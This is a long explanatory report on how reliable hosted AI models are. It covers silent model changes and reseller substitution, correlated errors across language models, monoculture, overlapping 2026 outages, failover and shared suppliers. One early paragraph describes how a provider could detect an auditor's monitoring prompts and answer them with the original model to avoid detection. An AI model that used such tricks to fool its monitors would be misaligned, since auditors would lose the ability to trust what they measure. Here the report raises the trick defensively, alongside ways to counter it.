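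Closed models present another problem because nobody outside the company has reference weights. A customer can compare an endpoint's answers with its earlier ones, which may reveal a change since the first sample but not one made before it. A reseller's endpoint is easier to check, since the original provider's endpoint can serve as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing in this way to three unofficial resellers. At one, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave detectably different answers from OpenAI's endpoints on mathematics and science questions. According to the study, passing such a test does not certify a reseller as honest, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor tried.

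A dishonest provider could recognise the monitoring prompts and send them to the original model. This would be risky because other prompts could expose the difference, and the damage to its reputation would be worse than if it had admitted the update. An auditor can make this deception harder by varying the prompts.

Faults that affect only a few requests are also difficult to detect. When Anthropic's router began misdirecting 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 in August 2025, a check of 15 independent requests would have included no misdirected ones about 89 per cent of the time. Even if one had been misdirected, a single odd answer would have looked like ordinary variation. These methods are much better at detecting a change that applies to every request.

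### What providers disclose

Providers could make much of this testing unnecessary by announcing their changes. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan et al.), the latest edition, found that all 13 companies published a change log, but six of them (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. A deployer may then read that a model has improved but be unable to tell which version it is using or how long that version will remain available.

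The companies earned 69 per cent of the available points for information about releases, one of their best results in the index. Judging by the published totals, about seven of the 13 disclosed the quantization of the model that customers receive. Overall scores ranged from 95 out of 100 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, which suggests that companies have considerable choice in how open they are.

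A point for a change log shows only that the log exists, and the log may omit some changes to the serving stack. The index also scores companies that develop models, but 33 of the 37 suspected changes in 2025 were at Fireworks, Lambda, Nebius and Chutes, which mainly host models that others developed. A deployer that uses Llama through one of these hosts learns little about its endpoint from Meta's score.

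### What a pinned version fixes

Many providers let a deployer pin a version, which means requesting a particular release by its full name instead of the newest one. The name usually includes a number or a date, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Pinning prevents the kind of unexpected change that the 2023 study measured, in which the same short name leads to a new model a few months later. It also gives the deployer time to test a new version before switching.

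A pinned model name normally refers to a set of weights. The provider can still change the chips, kernels, compiler, routing and sampling code. Unless it promises otherwise, it can also quantize the weights or edit any hidden instructions it adds to requests. Claude's weights stayed the same during the faults of August 2025, so pinning would not have protected users. Changes to hidden instructions alone can have large effects. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

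Even the name of a specific model version may not always refer to the same weights. Together redirected requests for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 to another model. It announced the change in its change log, but unmonitored software would have kept running on the replacement without receiving an error. Deployers would be safer if requests for a retired version returned an error, because they could then choose the replacement themselves.

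OpenAI's record looks better on the one dated version that the researchers charted, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. They detected no change in it on OpenAI's own endpoint between June and December 2025, but they did detect a change in a GPT-4o endpoint on Microsoft's Azure over the same months. Deployers that buy the same model from different companies may therefore need to check each company's endpoint separately.

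A deployer that needs complete control can run its own copy of a model with public weights. For others, it is sensible to pin the model version, run a small check every hour, and repeat the full product tests when the check detects a change. The check cannot show whether the product has become worse, but it saves the deployer from running thousands of tests when nothing has changed.

An advantage of depending on a shared endpoint is that one monitor can detect a change for all the endpoint's customers, if the change applies to every request. The monitor would cost a few dollars a year. Someone would have to run it and publish the results, but deployers would not have to pool their test results or reveal anything about their products.

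## Do different models fail on the same questions?

A deployer can guard against one provider's faults by switching to another provider's model, or by giving both models the same question and comparing the answers. Either precaution works better if the models make different mistakes.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one set of four-option questions, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if each had picked randomly from the three wrong options. A deployer comparing the two answers would have seen no disagreement in most cases where both were wrong.

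### Agreement between wrong answers

The multiple-choice results came from two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford's Helm project and the other by Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Both used questions from MMLU, a test covering subjects such as history, law and computer science. Most of the Hugging Face questions had ten options, so models were less likely to agree by chance there.

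| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer more often than chance in every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm. The measure excludes questions that either model got right, so two models do not appear similar just because both are accurate. But it does not measure how often two models fail on the same question.

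For a third data set, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated a quarter of the 1,800 combinations themselves and counted any difference from their own rating as the model's error. For two average models from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an odd rating by the researchers would count as an error by every model.

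### Provider, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues estimated how much each characteristic of a pair of models contributed to their agreement on wrong answers. Coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 on Hugging Face, where that information was available. Changing provider therefore removes only a small part of the agreement.

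Accuracy had a large effect on how often models agreed on Helm. The estimates imply 60 per cent agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74 per cent between two whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average. On Hugging Face, agreement rises from 40 to 45 per cent in the same comparison.

On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A deployer that bought both as a safeguard would have had practically one model, at least for these questions.

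Two models can give the same wrong answer without having learned the same falsehood. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and if the answer key is wrong, two correct models will appear to share an error. Both effects could be stronger among accurate models, because they no longer make the easy mistakes.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) asked 38 models, including GPT-5.6, each question in ten benchmarks five times. To correct for wrong answers that attract models in general, they used the other 36 models to estimate that attraction for every pair. After this correction, the pairs still agreed more than expected, typically by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The correction does not account for question difficulty, so the remaining agreement includes the tendency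 of all models to fail on hard questions.

They also found a way to predict which pairs would fail together. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together, which is more when the texts share more patterns. After they adjusted for the mix of characters, the excess agreement was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for the least alike. A deployer could use this method to shortlist a backup without access to the models' weights, though the researchers have not tested whether a backup chosen this way reduces failures.

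### Current models from different companies

The models in the 2025 study are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that had to choose the better of two answers to a prompt. With only two choices, judges that are both wrong have chosen the same wrong answer, so this test measures how often models fail on the same items.

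On 400 pairs of answers, the three judges were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (95 per cent interval 0.42 to 0.68), and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have with independent errors. In a larger group of six leading models, judges from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with one another.

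The correlation among the leading models hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for how hard smaller open models had found each item, so difficulty explained little of it. Mistakes in the reference labels could still be a cause. If 2 per cent of the labels were wrong, three judges that answered those items correctly would all be marked wrong on them, which would account for a quarter of an 8 per cent error rate.

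The figure for forecasts is higher but harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures came from earlier, separate research. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

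### How shared faults add up

Correlation does not change how many failures there are on average. It changes whether they arrive steadily or all at once. Suppose $N$ users each make one request and each has a probability $p$ of failing. Let $X_i$ be 1 if user $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two users' failures. Each user contributes a variance of $p(1-p)$, and each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of users contributes a covariance of $r\,p(1-p)$. The variance of the share of users who fail is therefore

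$$\frac{N\,p(1-p) + N(N-1)\,r\,p(1-p)}{N^2} = p(1-p)\left[r+\frac{1-r}{N}\right]$$

As $N$ grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same. The table gives the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) for a failure rate of 2 per cent.

| Correlation r | 10,000 users | 1,000,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 points | 0.014 points |
| 0.001 | 0.46 points | 0.44 points |
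| 0.01 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 0.1 | 4.4 points | 4.4 points |
| 1 | 14 points | 14 points |

With 10,000 users, about 200 fail on average in every row. If their failures are independent, the number is usually close to 200, with a standard deviation of 14. If the correlation between failures is 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 440. That correlation would arise if, for example, 12 per cent of users failed on one day in six and nobody failed on the other five.

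Independent run-to-run noise belongs in the first row. It can make any one answer unreliable, but it averages out across many users. A fault in shared weights or a shared serving stack raises every user's chance of failure at the same time, so adding more users doesn't cancel it out. The extreme case is an outage that stops every request, where the correlation is 1.

Using the same model does not by itself make $r$ large. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested whether there were groups of questions that one model tended to get right or wrong together. It found no detectable pattern when answers were drawn independently, but it did find one when all the questions in one pass through the test shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. When customers ask unrelated questions, errors in the answers they receive may therefore be almost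 independent until an update, a server fault or a widely copied prompt affects all of those customers.

### What a second and third model add

Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by using three and taking a majority vote. If three models each err with probability $p$ on a question with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

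The first term covers the three ways exactly two models can be wrong, and the second covers all three being wrong. At $p = 10\%$, the sum is 2.8 per cent. If the models always err on the same questions, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so paying for three models makes the deployer's system no more reliable than using one.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 came closer to the second case. Their average error rate was about 8 per cent, so if their errors had been independent, the majority would have been wrong 1.8 per cent of the time. It was actually wrong 6.7 per cent of the time. On 300 further pairs about safety, the judges were right 71 per cent of the time on average, but their majority was right only 68 per cent of the time.

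The earlier formula for the effective number of independent runs in a set of repeated tasks also applies to correlated models. Three models with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to $3/(1+2\times 0.56)$, or about 1.4, independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this number above $1/0.56$, or about 1.8.

Greater independence among models does not guarantee a more accurate majority vote. Hossain and colleagues found that small open models shared few errors with the leading ones but made many more errors overall. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority of all 11 was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok.

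These results concern errors in the models' judgement. A second provider is a much better safeguard against a fault in the first provider's serving stack than against such errors. When Anthropic's router sent some requests to Claude to the wrong servers in 2025, for example, another company's model would have been unaffected.

### Why running one model again does not help much

A deployer could avoid the cost of a second provider by asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, which reduces random errors. The erratic agent described earlier has an 80 per cent chance of solving any task. If it ran five times independently and there were only one possible wrong answer, its most common answer would be correct in 94 per cent of cases.

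Majority voting makes a model give its most likely answer more often, even when that answer is wrong. If the model gets a question wrong in 80 per cent of single runs, the majority of five runs will be wrong 94 per cent of the time.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the two kinds of error separately. They gave 15 open models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and collected about 350 answers from each model to each question. An answer's error has a part that all the model's runs on that question share and a part peculiar to the run. If the variances of these parts are $A$ and $B$, the error of an average of $N$ runs has variance

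$$A+\frac{B}{N}$$

Repetition reduces only $B$. For the typical model, $A$ made up 91 per cent of the total, and averaging 30 runs reduced the error by 1.7 per cent. The reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent if the runs had also been unbiased on each question.

Letting copies of a model discuss the question did not help either. After three rounds, their answers were 93 per cent less spread out, but their shared error was the same. Somebody who saw only the final answers might have taken the agreement as a sign of accuracy. Teams of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6 per cent less error than teams of a single model, but no mixed team beat the most accurate model.

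All 15 models were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters. Rough estimates may also be unusually prone to shared error, and repetition should help more on questions where a model's mistakes are mostly slips. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar problem with larger models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, and on six questions, all four models tested were wrong. The sample is too small to estimate a rate of shared error.

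### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers in the 1970s and 1980s hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their results with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

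Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the 1,255 tests.

Different programmers had made the same subtle mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not always after rounding. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. About half of the faults affected more than one program, including programs from both universities.

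Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs never fail on half of the inputs, and each fails independently on 20 per cent of the rest. Each fails on 10 per cent of all inputs, so if their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 1 per cent. Instead, both fail on 4 per cent of the hard half, which is 2 per cent overall. Other factors, such as overlapping training data, also make language models more likely to fail together.

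Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other programs, and did not claim that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method still criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had examined only one aspect of the method, whether versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence where the required reliability is extremely high.

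*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that language models have made extra versions of a program cheap, which makes the question practical again. If one model writes all the versions, their errors come from that model's tendencies rather than from the students' separate misunderstandings.

### When every employer uses the same model

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The obvious danger is that one fault will affect them all. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even without such a fault.

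In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

If two firms hire in turn from the same applicants using the same algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm relies on its own staff instead, their independent assessment may identify a strong candidate whom the algorithm underrated. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the staff, that second opinion can be worth more than the extra accuracy. Both firms may still choose the algorithm, because each gains from it when hiring first, while its rival loses out because the best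 candidate is already gone.

The result depends on two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. A firm that hires second must also do better when its competitor used a less accurate ranking. Then, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though they would hire better people if neither used it.

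The loss from sharing an algorithm may be small. In one example with two firms and three candidates, the hires were worth about 4 per cent less than if both firms had relied on their staff. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the loss was about 0.2 per cent. The loss disappears when the algorithm is much more accurate than the staff, and in one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

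Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate such a market. In one simulation, every firm was filling the same kind of job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms instead each picked a quarter at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When the 20 firms used different language models, about 20 per cent got none. If they all used the same model, 75 per cent would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. Some of those rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable.

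A second simulation gave each of 30 firms one vacancy and let 60 applicants choose between offers. Half the applicants found a job however the firms ranked them, so correlation affected only who was hired and where. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model, because those it ranked highest had many offers to choose from. Of the language-model options, employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

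### When one better model does less harm

Later work has questioned how much monoculture matters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss is modest if firms can choose whether to adopt the shared technology. It adds that the shared system could itself combine many algorithms. In its simulations, a shared combination did best, separate algorithms did almost as well, and a single shared algorithm was further behind. The combination's advantage depends on its members having independent information, which leading language models seem to lack.

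The simplest defence of a shared model is that it fails less often. If separate models fail on 4 per cent of requests and a better shared one fails on 2 per cent, the shared model halves the expected number of failures, however correlated they are. It therefore does less harm overall if each failure does about the same harm regardless of how many others happen at the same time, as is probably true of spelling mistakes in marketing emails.

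The answer can change when staff can fix only a limited number of failures at a time. Suppose that 10,000 customers each make one request a day and that staff can fix 500 failures a day. Separate models that fail independently would cause about 400 failures a day and almost never more than 500, so staff could fix them all. Suppose the shared model fails on only one day in six, but affects 1,200 customers each time. It would cause half as many failures over time, but leave 700 customers without help on each bad day. Similarly, losses can grow when many investors act on the same wrong advice and their trades move the price against them.

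A shared model can still be the better choice in such cases if deployers can quickly notice when it is performing badly and switch to a backup. A backup that fails on the same requests would not help, so deployers have to test it on requests that the main model gets wrong.

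## When several AI services stopped on the same day

A backup model helps only if it is working when the main one fails. On 3 September 2026, outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped for 93 minutes, so a deployer's main model and backup could have failed together. Outages are common, but Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it was unusual for all three services to go down at once.

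### Three outages in under four hours

| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | What the company blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | A "routing error" |

The start times for Claude and Grok come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Ticong (2026) calculated the 93-minute overlap, from 14:43 to 16:16, in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. OpenAI posted its first public notice at 14:58, 15 minutes after the fault began, according to *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of the status updates from the monitoring company Pulsetic.

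Anthropic and OpenAI both reported "elevated errors", meaning that more requests than usual failed. According to Anthropic's updates, copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), the company had identified the cause by 13:41, but it did not say what the cause was. At 13:50 it listed the affected models as Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5, Fable 5 and three versions of Opus. By 15:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were still failing. The errors affected the API as well as Anthropic's own products, so they reached companies that had built on Claude.

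Some users also had trouble with Google's Gemini, which led to reports of a four-provider outage. Google did not confirm an incident, and its cloud status history showed none for that day.

### What connects Claude and Grok

SpaceXAI blamed an outage at "our Memphis compute center" and apologised to "our impacted compute partners" without naming them. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) includes the full statement. Musk promised corrective action but did not say what had gone wrong.

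Anthropic, one of SpaceX's compute partners, agreed in May 2026 to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with computing power equal to about 276,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that the rent is $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI's (2026) entry on Colossus 2, a newer and larger site, cites a source on Anthropic's use of that site from June 2026.

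The timing suggests that the Memphis failure affected Claude too. Claude's errors began within seven minutes of Grok's. Even if Claude had one incident every day, starting at a random time, the chance of one starting that close to Grok's would be about 1 per cent. Some of Claude's models failed while others kept working, as one would expect if Anthropic had lost part of its computing capacity, and its phrase "infrastructure issue" also fits. The most obvious alternative causes look unlikely. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found that Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds reported no downtime that day. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, said it was operating normally.

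The link is still an inference, since Anthropic did not confirm it in the days after the outage. SpaceXAI also did not say in its statement which Memphis site had failed. If Anthropic was using all of Colossus 1, Grok should have been running elsewhere, so a failure at Colossus 1 alone would not obviously explain Grok's outage. A failure at Colossus 2, or in equipment that serves both sites, would fit better. A shared fault in Memphis is the most likely explanation for both outages, but the public evidence does not show exactly what Claude and Grok shared.

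### Did people leaving Claude overload ChatGPT?

ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude. Some users of the social network X suggested that people who could not use Claude or Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it.

OpenAI told reporters that a routing error was responsible, and also posted a write-up on its status page. Such an error can overload ChatGPT even when the number of users hasn't increased. According to OpenAI, a change to its routing settings on 14 July 2026 sent ChatGPT's web traffic to too few servers and caused about 40 minutes of errors. Another update that month changed routing in a way that an internal service could not handle, which disrupted logins and conversations.

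An influx of users could still have made the September error worse, or prompted engineers to make the change that caused it. Testing this would require traffic figures showing whether ChatGPT's use had risen unusually before 14:43. Without those figures, the domino effect is a guess based on the order of the outages.

A coincidence is plausible. OpenAI had at least four incidents in the 12 days from 14 to 25 July. At that rate, the chance of a new one starting in any given three-hour period is about 4 per cent. That is low for a single Claude outage, but Claude has had many, so one was likely to overlap with an OpenAI incident eventually.

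### Microsoft and Claude on 13 November

On Friday 13 November 2026, Claude had two outages while Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook and Teams, was failing around the world. From 9:58 to 11:58 UTC, people had trouble signing in to Claude.ai and Claude Code. Hindustan Times reported that a broader incident from 13:09 to 15:38 slowed or disrupted those products, the API and several other products.

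Anthropic said that Microsoft's outage had broken its Microsoft 365 connector, which lets Claude search a customer's mail, calendar and files. The outage also affected Claude for Outlook. Anthropic did not blame Microsoft for Claude's two wider outages, and the shared date is weak evidence of a connection.

Switching to another provider's model would not have restored the connector's functions, because any assistant that reads a company's Outlook mail depends on Microsoft's servers. To keep answering customers during such an outage, a company needs a second copy of the essential documents or a way of working without them.

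### Whether AI outages are becoming more common

The network-measurement company Ookla analysed 3.72 million reports made by American users between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026 on Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. The reports were about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud services. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises the results.

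Ookla counted "high-signal disruption days", on which a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. The four AI services together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

The measure exaggerates the rise for a fast-growing service, because Ookla calculated each median over the whole period. Suppose a service's median is 50 reports a day, which puts the threshold for a disruption day at 500. Early on, when the service normally gets five reports a day, a serious outage that multiplies them by 20 produces only 100, too few to count. A year later, when it normally gets 200 a day, a minor fault that triples them produces 600 and passes the threshold. If normal reports then grew to 600 a day, even days without a fault would count.

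Reports about Claude roughly followed this pattern. There were almost none in early 2025, a steady number from mid-July as more people adopted it, and nearly three times as many in March 2026 as in February. That growth alone could have pushed many ordinary days over the threshold, although Claude may also have become less reliable.

The three services other than Claude had 12 disruption days in the first quarter of 2026. They probably also had all six disruption days recorded in the first quarter of 2025, when Claude had too few users to reach its threshold. Their total therefore roughly doubled, while the headline figure rose more than eightfold. With numbers this small, a few bad days could account for much of the increase.

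The companies' own uptime figures show a much smaller gap between Claude and ChatGPT than Ookla's data do. In early September 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had been available 99.64 per cent of the time over 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.4 per cent for Claude.ai. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* converts these to about eight hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude.ai. That is less than twice as much for Claude.ai, whereas Ookla recorded almost 20 times as many disruption days for Claude as for ChatGPT. The companies' figures and Ookla's cover different months, and each company decides for itself what to count as downtime.

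Ookla's figures are better evidence that more people now notice when an AI service fails than that the services have become less reliable. ChatGPT had four of the five days with the most reports for any AI service, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025, yet its median daily count was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier. Comparing each day's reports with the previous month's median would reduce the effect of user growth. The best data would be the share of requests that failed, which the providers have.

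### How failover works

A deployer can set up failover by putting a program called a gateway between its product and the providers. The gateway sends each request to the main model. If it receives an error code, or no answer within a set time, it sends the request to the backup. After repeated failures, it stops using the main model except for occasional test requests, and switches back when those succeed.

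Partial outages make these rules harder to choose. If 30 per cent of requests are failing, a single test request has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding, so the gateway may return to a provider that hasn't recovered. A safer rule would require, say, 50 successful tests in a row, but the gateway would then stay longer on the backup, which may be slower, more expensive or less accurate.

A backup that needs manual work during an outage may not be ready in time. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow to see whether employees can still complete the task without requesting new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers. This test can expose missing permissions, incompatible software and conversation histories that do not transfer.

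The backup model needs its own prompts because models respond differently to the same wording. It also needs its own tests, because the main model's results don't show how the backup will perform. The deployer has to repeat the tests when either model changes, even though the backup may handle requests on only a few days a year.

Agents are harder than chatbots to move to a backup provider. An agent might issue a refund just before its provider fails, and a backup that restarts the task could issue a second one. The deployer's software has to record every completed action and reject duplicates, because the backup cannot determine from an incomplete conversation which actions were completed.

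Capacity is the hardest part of failover for a deployer to test on its own. Suppose one provider handles 40 per cent of all requests and two others handle 30 per cent each, and each of the smaller two can take a fifth more than its usual load. If the largest fails and its customers split evenly between the other two, each receives 50 per cent of all requests but can handle only 36 per cent. More than a quarter of the requests sent to the two healthy providers would fail, including requests from their regular customers. Automatic retries by deployers' software would increase the load further.

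A deployer could switch to its backup provider successfully in every trial and still fail in a real outage, when thousands of others switch too. It can pay the backup provider to reserve capacity, but it will seldom use that capacity. A cheaper plan is to move only urgent work to the backup and delay the rest.

For some faults, such as Anthropic's misrouting in August 2025, the best backup is the same model on another platform, because the deployer can keep most of its prompts and tests. This backup would not help if the fault were in the model itself, or in a platform or data centre that both services share.

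### Shared suppliers and the value of a second provider

If two providers fail independently, with each unavailable for a small share of the time, they are rarely down together. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of time for which each is down through its own faults, and let $c$ be the share for which a supplier they both use is down. Both are then unavailable for a share

$$c+(1-c)\,ab$$

If $a$ is 0.36 per cent and $b$ is 0.6 per cent, like the figures for ChatGPT and Claude.ai, two services with no shared supplier would be down at the same time for about three minutes in 90 days. If they shared a supplier that was down 0.05 per cent of the time, they would both be down for about 68 minutes, nearly all of it because of the supplier. Even a very reliable shared supplier can therefore remove most of the benefit of a second provider.

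Customers often cannot find out which suppliers their providers share. On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's API had errors over nearly seven hours. OpenAI traced the problem to failed network maintenance at "an infrastructure provider". When the network recovered, the same supplier's automatic protection against attacks caused a second disruption. Two days earlier, unplanned maintenance by an infrastructure provider had stopped some people from logging in to OpenAI's products, although its models kept running.

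BTW Media reported during the outage of 23 July that OpenAI had not said which supplier was involved. A deployer with a backup at another company could not tell whether that company used the same supplier, or whether switching would be safe.

Public information about Colossus 1 could also have misled deployers. When Anthropic announced the deal, it said it would use the site for Claude's Pro and Max subscribers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). A deployer using the API might reasonably have thought that a failure in Memphis would not affect it. But Claude's API also had errors on 3 September. If the Memphis outage was the cause, Anthropic may have been using the site more widely by then, or may have moved subscribers' requests to servers that the API needed.

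Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Google has its own agreement to use SpaceX's computing power. Buying Claude, Gemini and Grok from three companies therefore does not guarantee three separate sets of machines. In Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), Luke Kehoe of Ookla said that businesses take on the risks of both AI providers and the cloud companies those providers depend on.

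This secrecy is about suppliers and has little to do with whether anyone can read a model's weights. A power loss at a data centre stops a simple, deterministic program just as it stops Claude. Customers also notice at once, because requests return errors instead of plausible wrong answers. The models' opacity and non-determinism therefore did not cause the September and November outages, and did little to hide them. Dependence on shared suppliers can spread an outage, and secrecy about them prevents customers from preparing for it. Charlie Dai of the research company Forrester made a similar point to ITPro and recommended that businesses map both their AI providers and the infrastructure those providers rely on.

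### When a company withdraws access on purpose

A provider can also end a service by choice. Willison quotes a customer who had just spent time and money moving to xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast when xAI announced that it would withdraw the model in less than two weeks. The model had come out only the previous November, and the customer complained that xAI offered no fast and cheap alternative. Willison wondered whether xAI had been running such models on Colossus 1, which it was about to hand over to Anthropic. He had no confirmation, but if he was right, a third company lost access to its model because of a deal between two providers.

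Providers may also cut off a customer because of who owns it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it planned to end access for Cursor, which makes a coding tool, after SpaceX bought the company.

Anthropic's computing supply depends partly on a competitor's decision. Musk has said that SpaceX can end the Colossus agreement early with enough notice, and that it might need the capacity back if computing power became very scarce. Other data centres would probably have little to spare either, so Anthropic might have to limit how much its customers could use Claude, even though neither its models nor its software had failed.

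Failover also helps when a provider withdraws a model, and notice gives the deployer time to prepare. But a withdrawal is usually permanent, so the backup becomes the main model and the deployer has to choose, adapt and test a new backup. It first has to check, as far as it can, that the two models do not rely on the same data centre.

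## How financial supervisors assess shared AI providers

A bank cannot reliably find out whether its main and backup AI providers use the same data centre. Financial supervisors have a better chance, because they can make every bank list its suppliers and then compare the lists. They have also tried to work out how a fault in a shared model could turn into a financial crisis.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) examined which features of AI could worsen each of five known sources of financial crises. They wrote their paper, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole.

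### Five sources of crisis and eleven features of AI

A bank's depositors can withdraw their money at any time, but the bank has lent most of it out in loans that take years to be repaid. This liquidity mismatch does little harm while depositors have no reason to think about the bank's health. If bad news worries them, they all try to withdraw at once and the bank cannot pay.

The other sources are common exposure, where many institutions face the same risk; interconnectedness, where one institution's losses reach others; a lack of substitutes for a critical service; and leverage, where borrowing magnifies booms and busts.

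| Feature of AI | How it could contribute to a crisis |
|---|---|
| Monitoring challenges | Nobody sees indirect exposures, or learns that a service has no substitute, until a crisis |
| Concentration and entry barriers | A few providers become hubs, and leaving one that fails is expensive |
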